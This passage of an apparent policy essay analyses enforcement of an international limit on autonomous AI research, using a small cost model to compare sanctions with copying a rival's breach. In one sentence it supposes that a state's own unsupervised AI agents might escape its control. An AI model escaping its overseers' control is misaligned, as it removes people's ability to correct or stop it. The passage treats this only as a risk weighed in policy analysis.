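Imitation looks like the most serious of these difficulties, because it can happen even when the evidence is good and nobody vetoes a response. The United States tested a ground-launched missile of the kind the missile treaty had banned 16 days after leaving the treaty in 2019. Copying a breach is often legal, because a serious breach can release the other side from the treaty. It is also cheaper than sanctions and popular with people who already wanted to build what the treaty banned.

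Suppose a government finds a rival cheating. It would lose 10 if it did nothing and kept to the rule, and 6 if it copied the breach and resumed the race. It would lose 3 by imposing sanctions, which would stop the rival if they worked. If they failed, it would lose the 10 as well. Sanctions are then the better choice only if their chance of success is above 70%, and few sanctions are that likely to work. If the government believed that racing was dangerous in itself, because its own unsupervised agents might escape its control, it might expect to lose 9 by copying instead of 6. It would then choose sanctions with any chance of success above 40%.

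For most weapons, the threat of imitation helps sustain a treaty, since a state gains little from cheating if its rival will soon do the same. But if an autonomy limit on AI research is meant to prevent an accident that could happen to either side, a rival that copies the breach adds a second project that could cause one. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.
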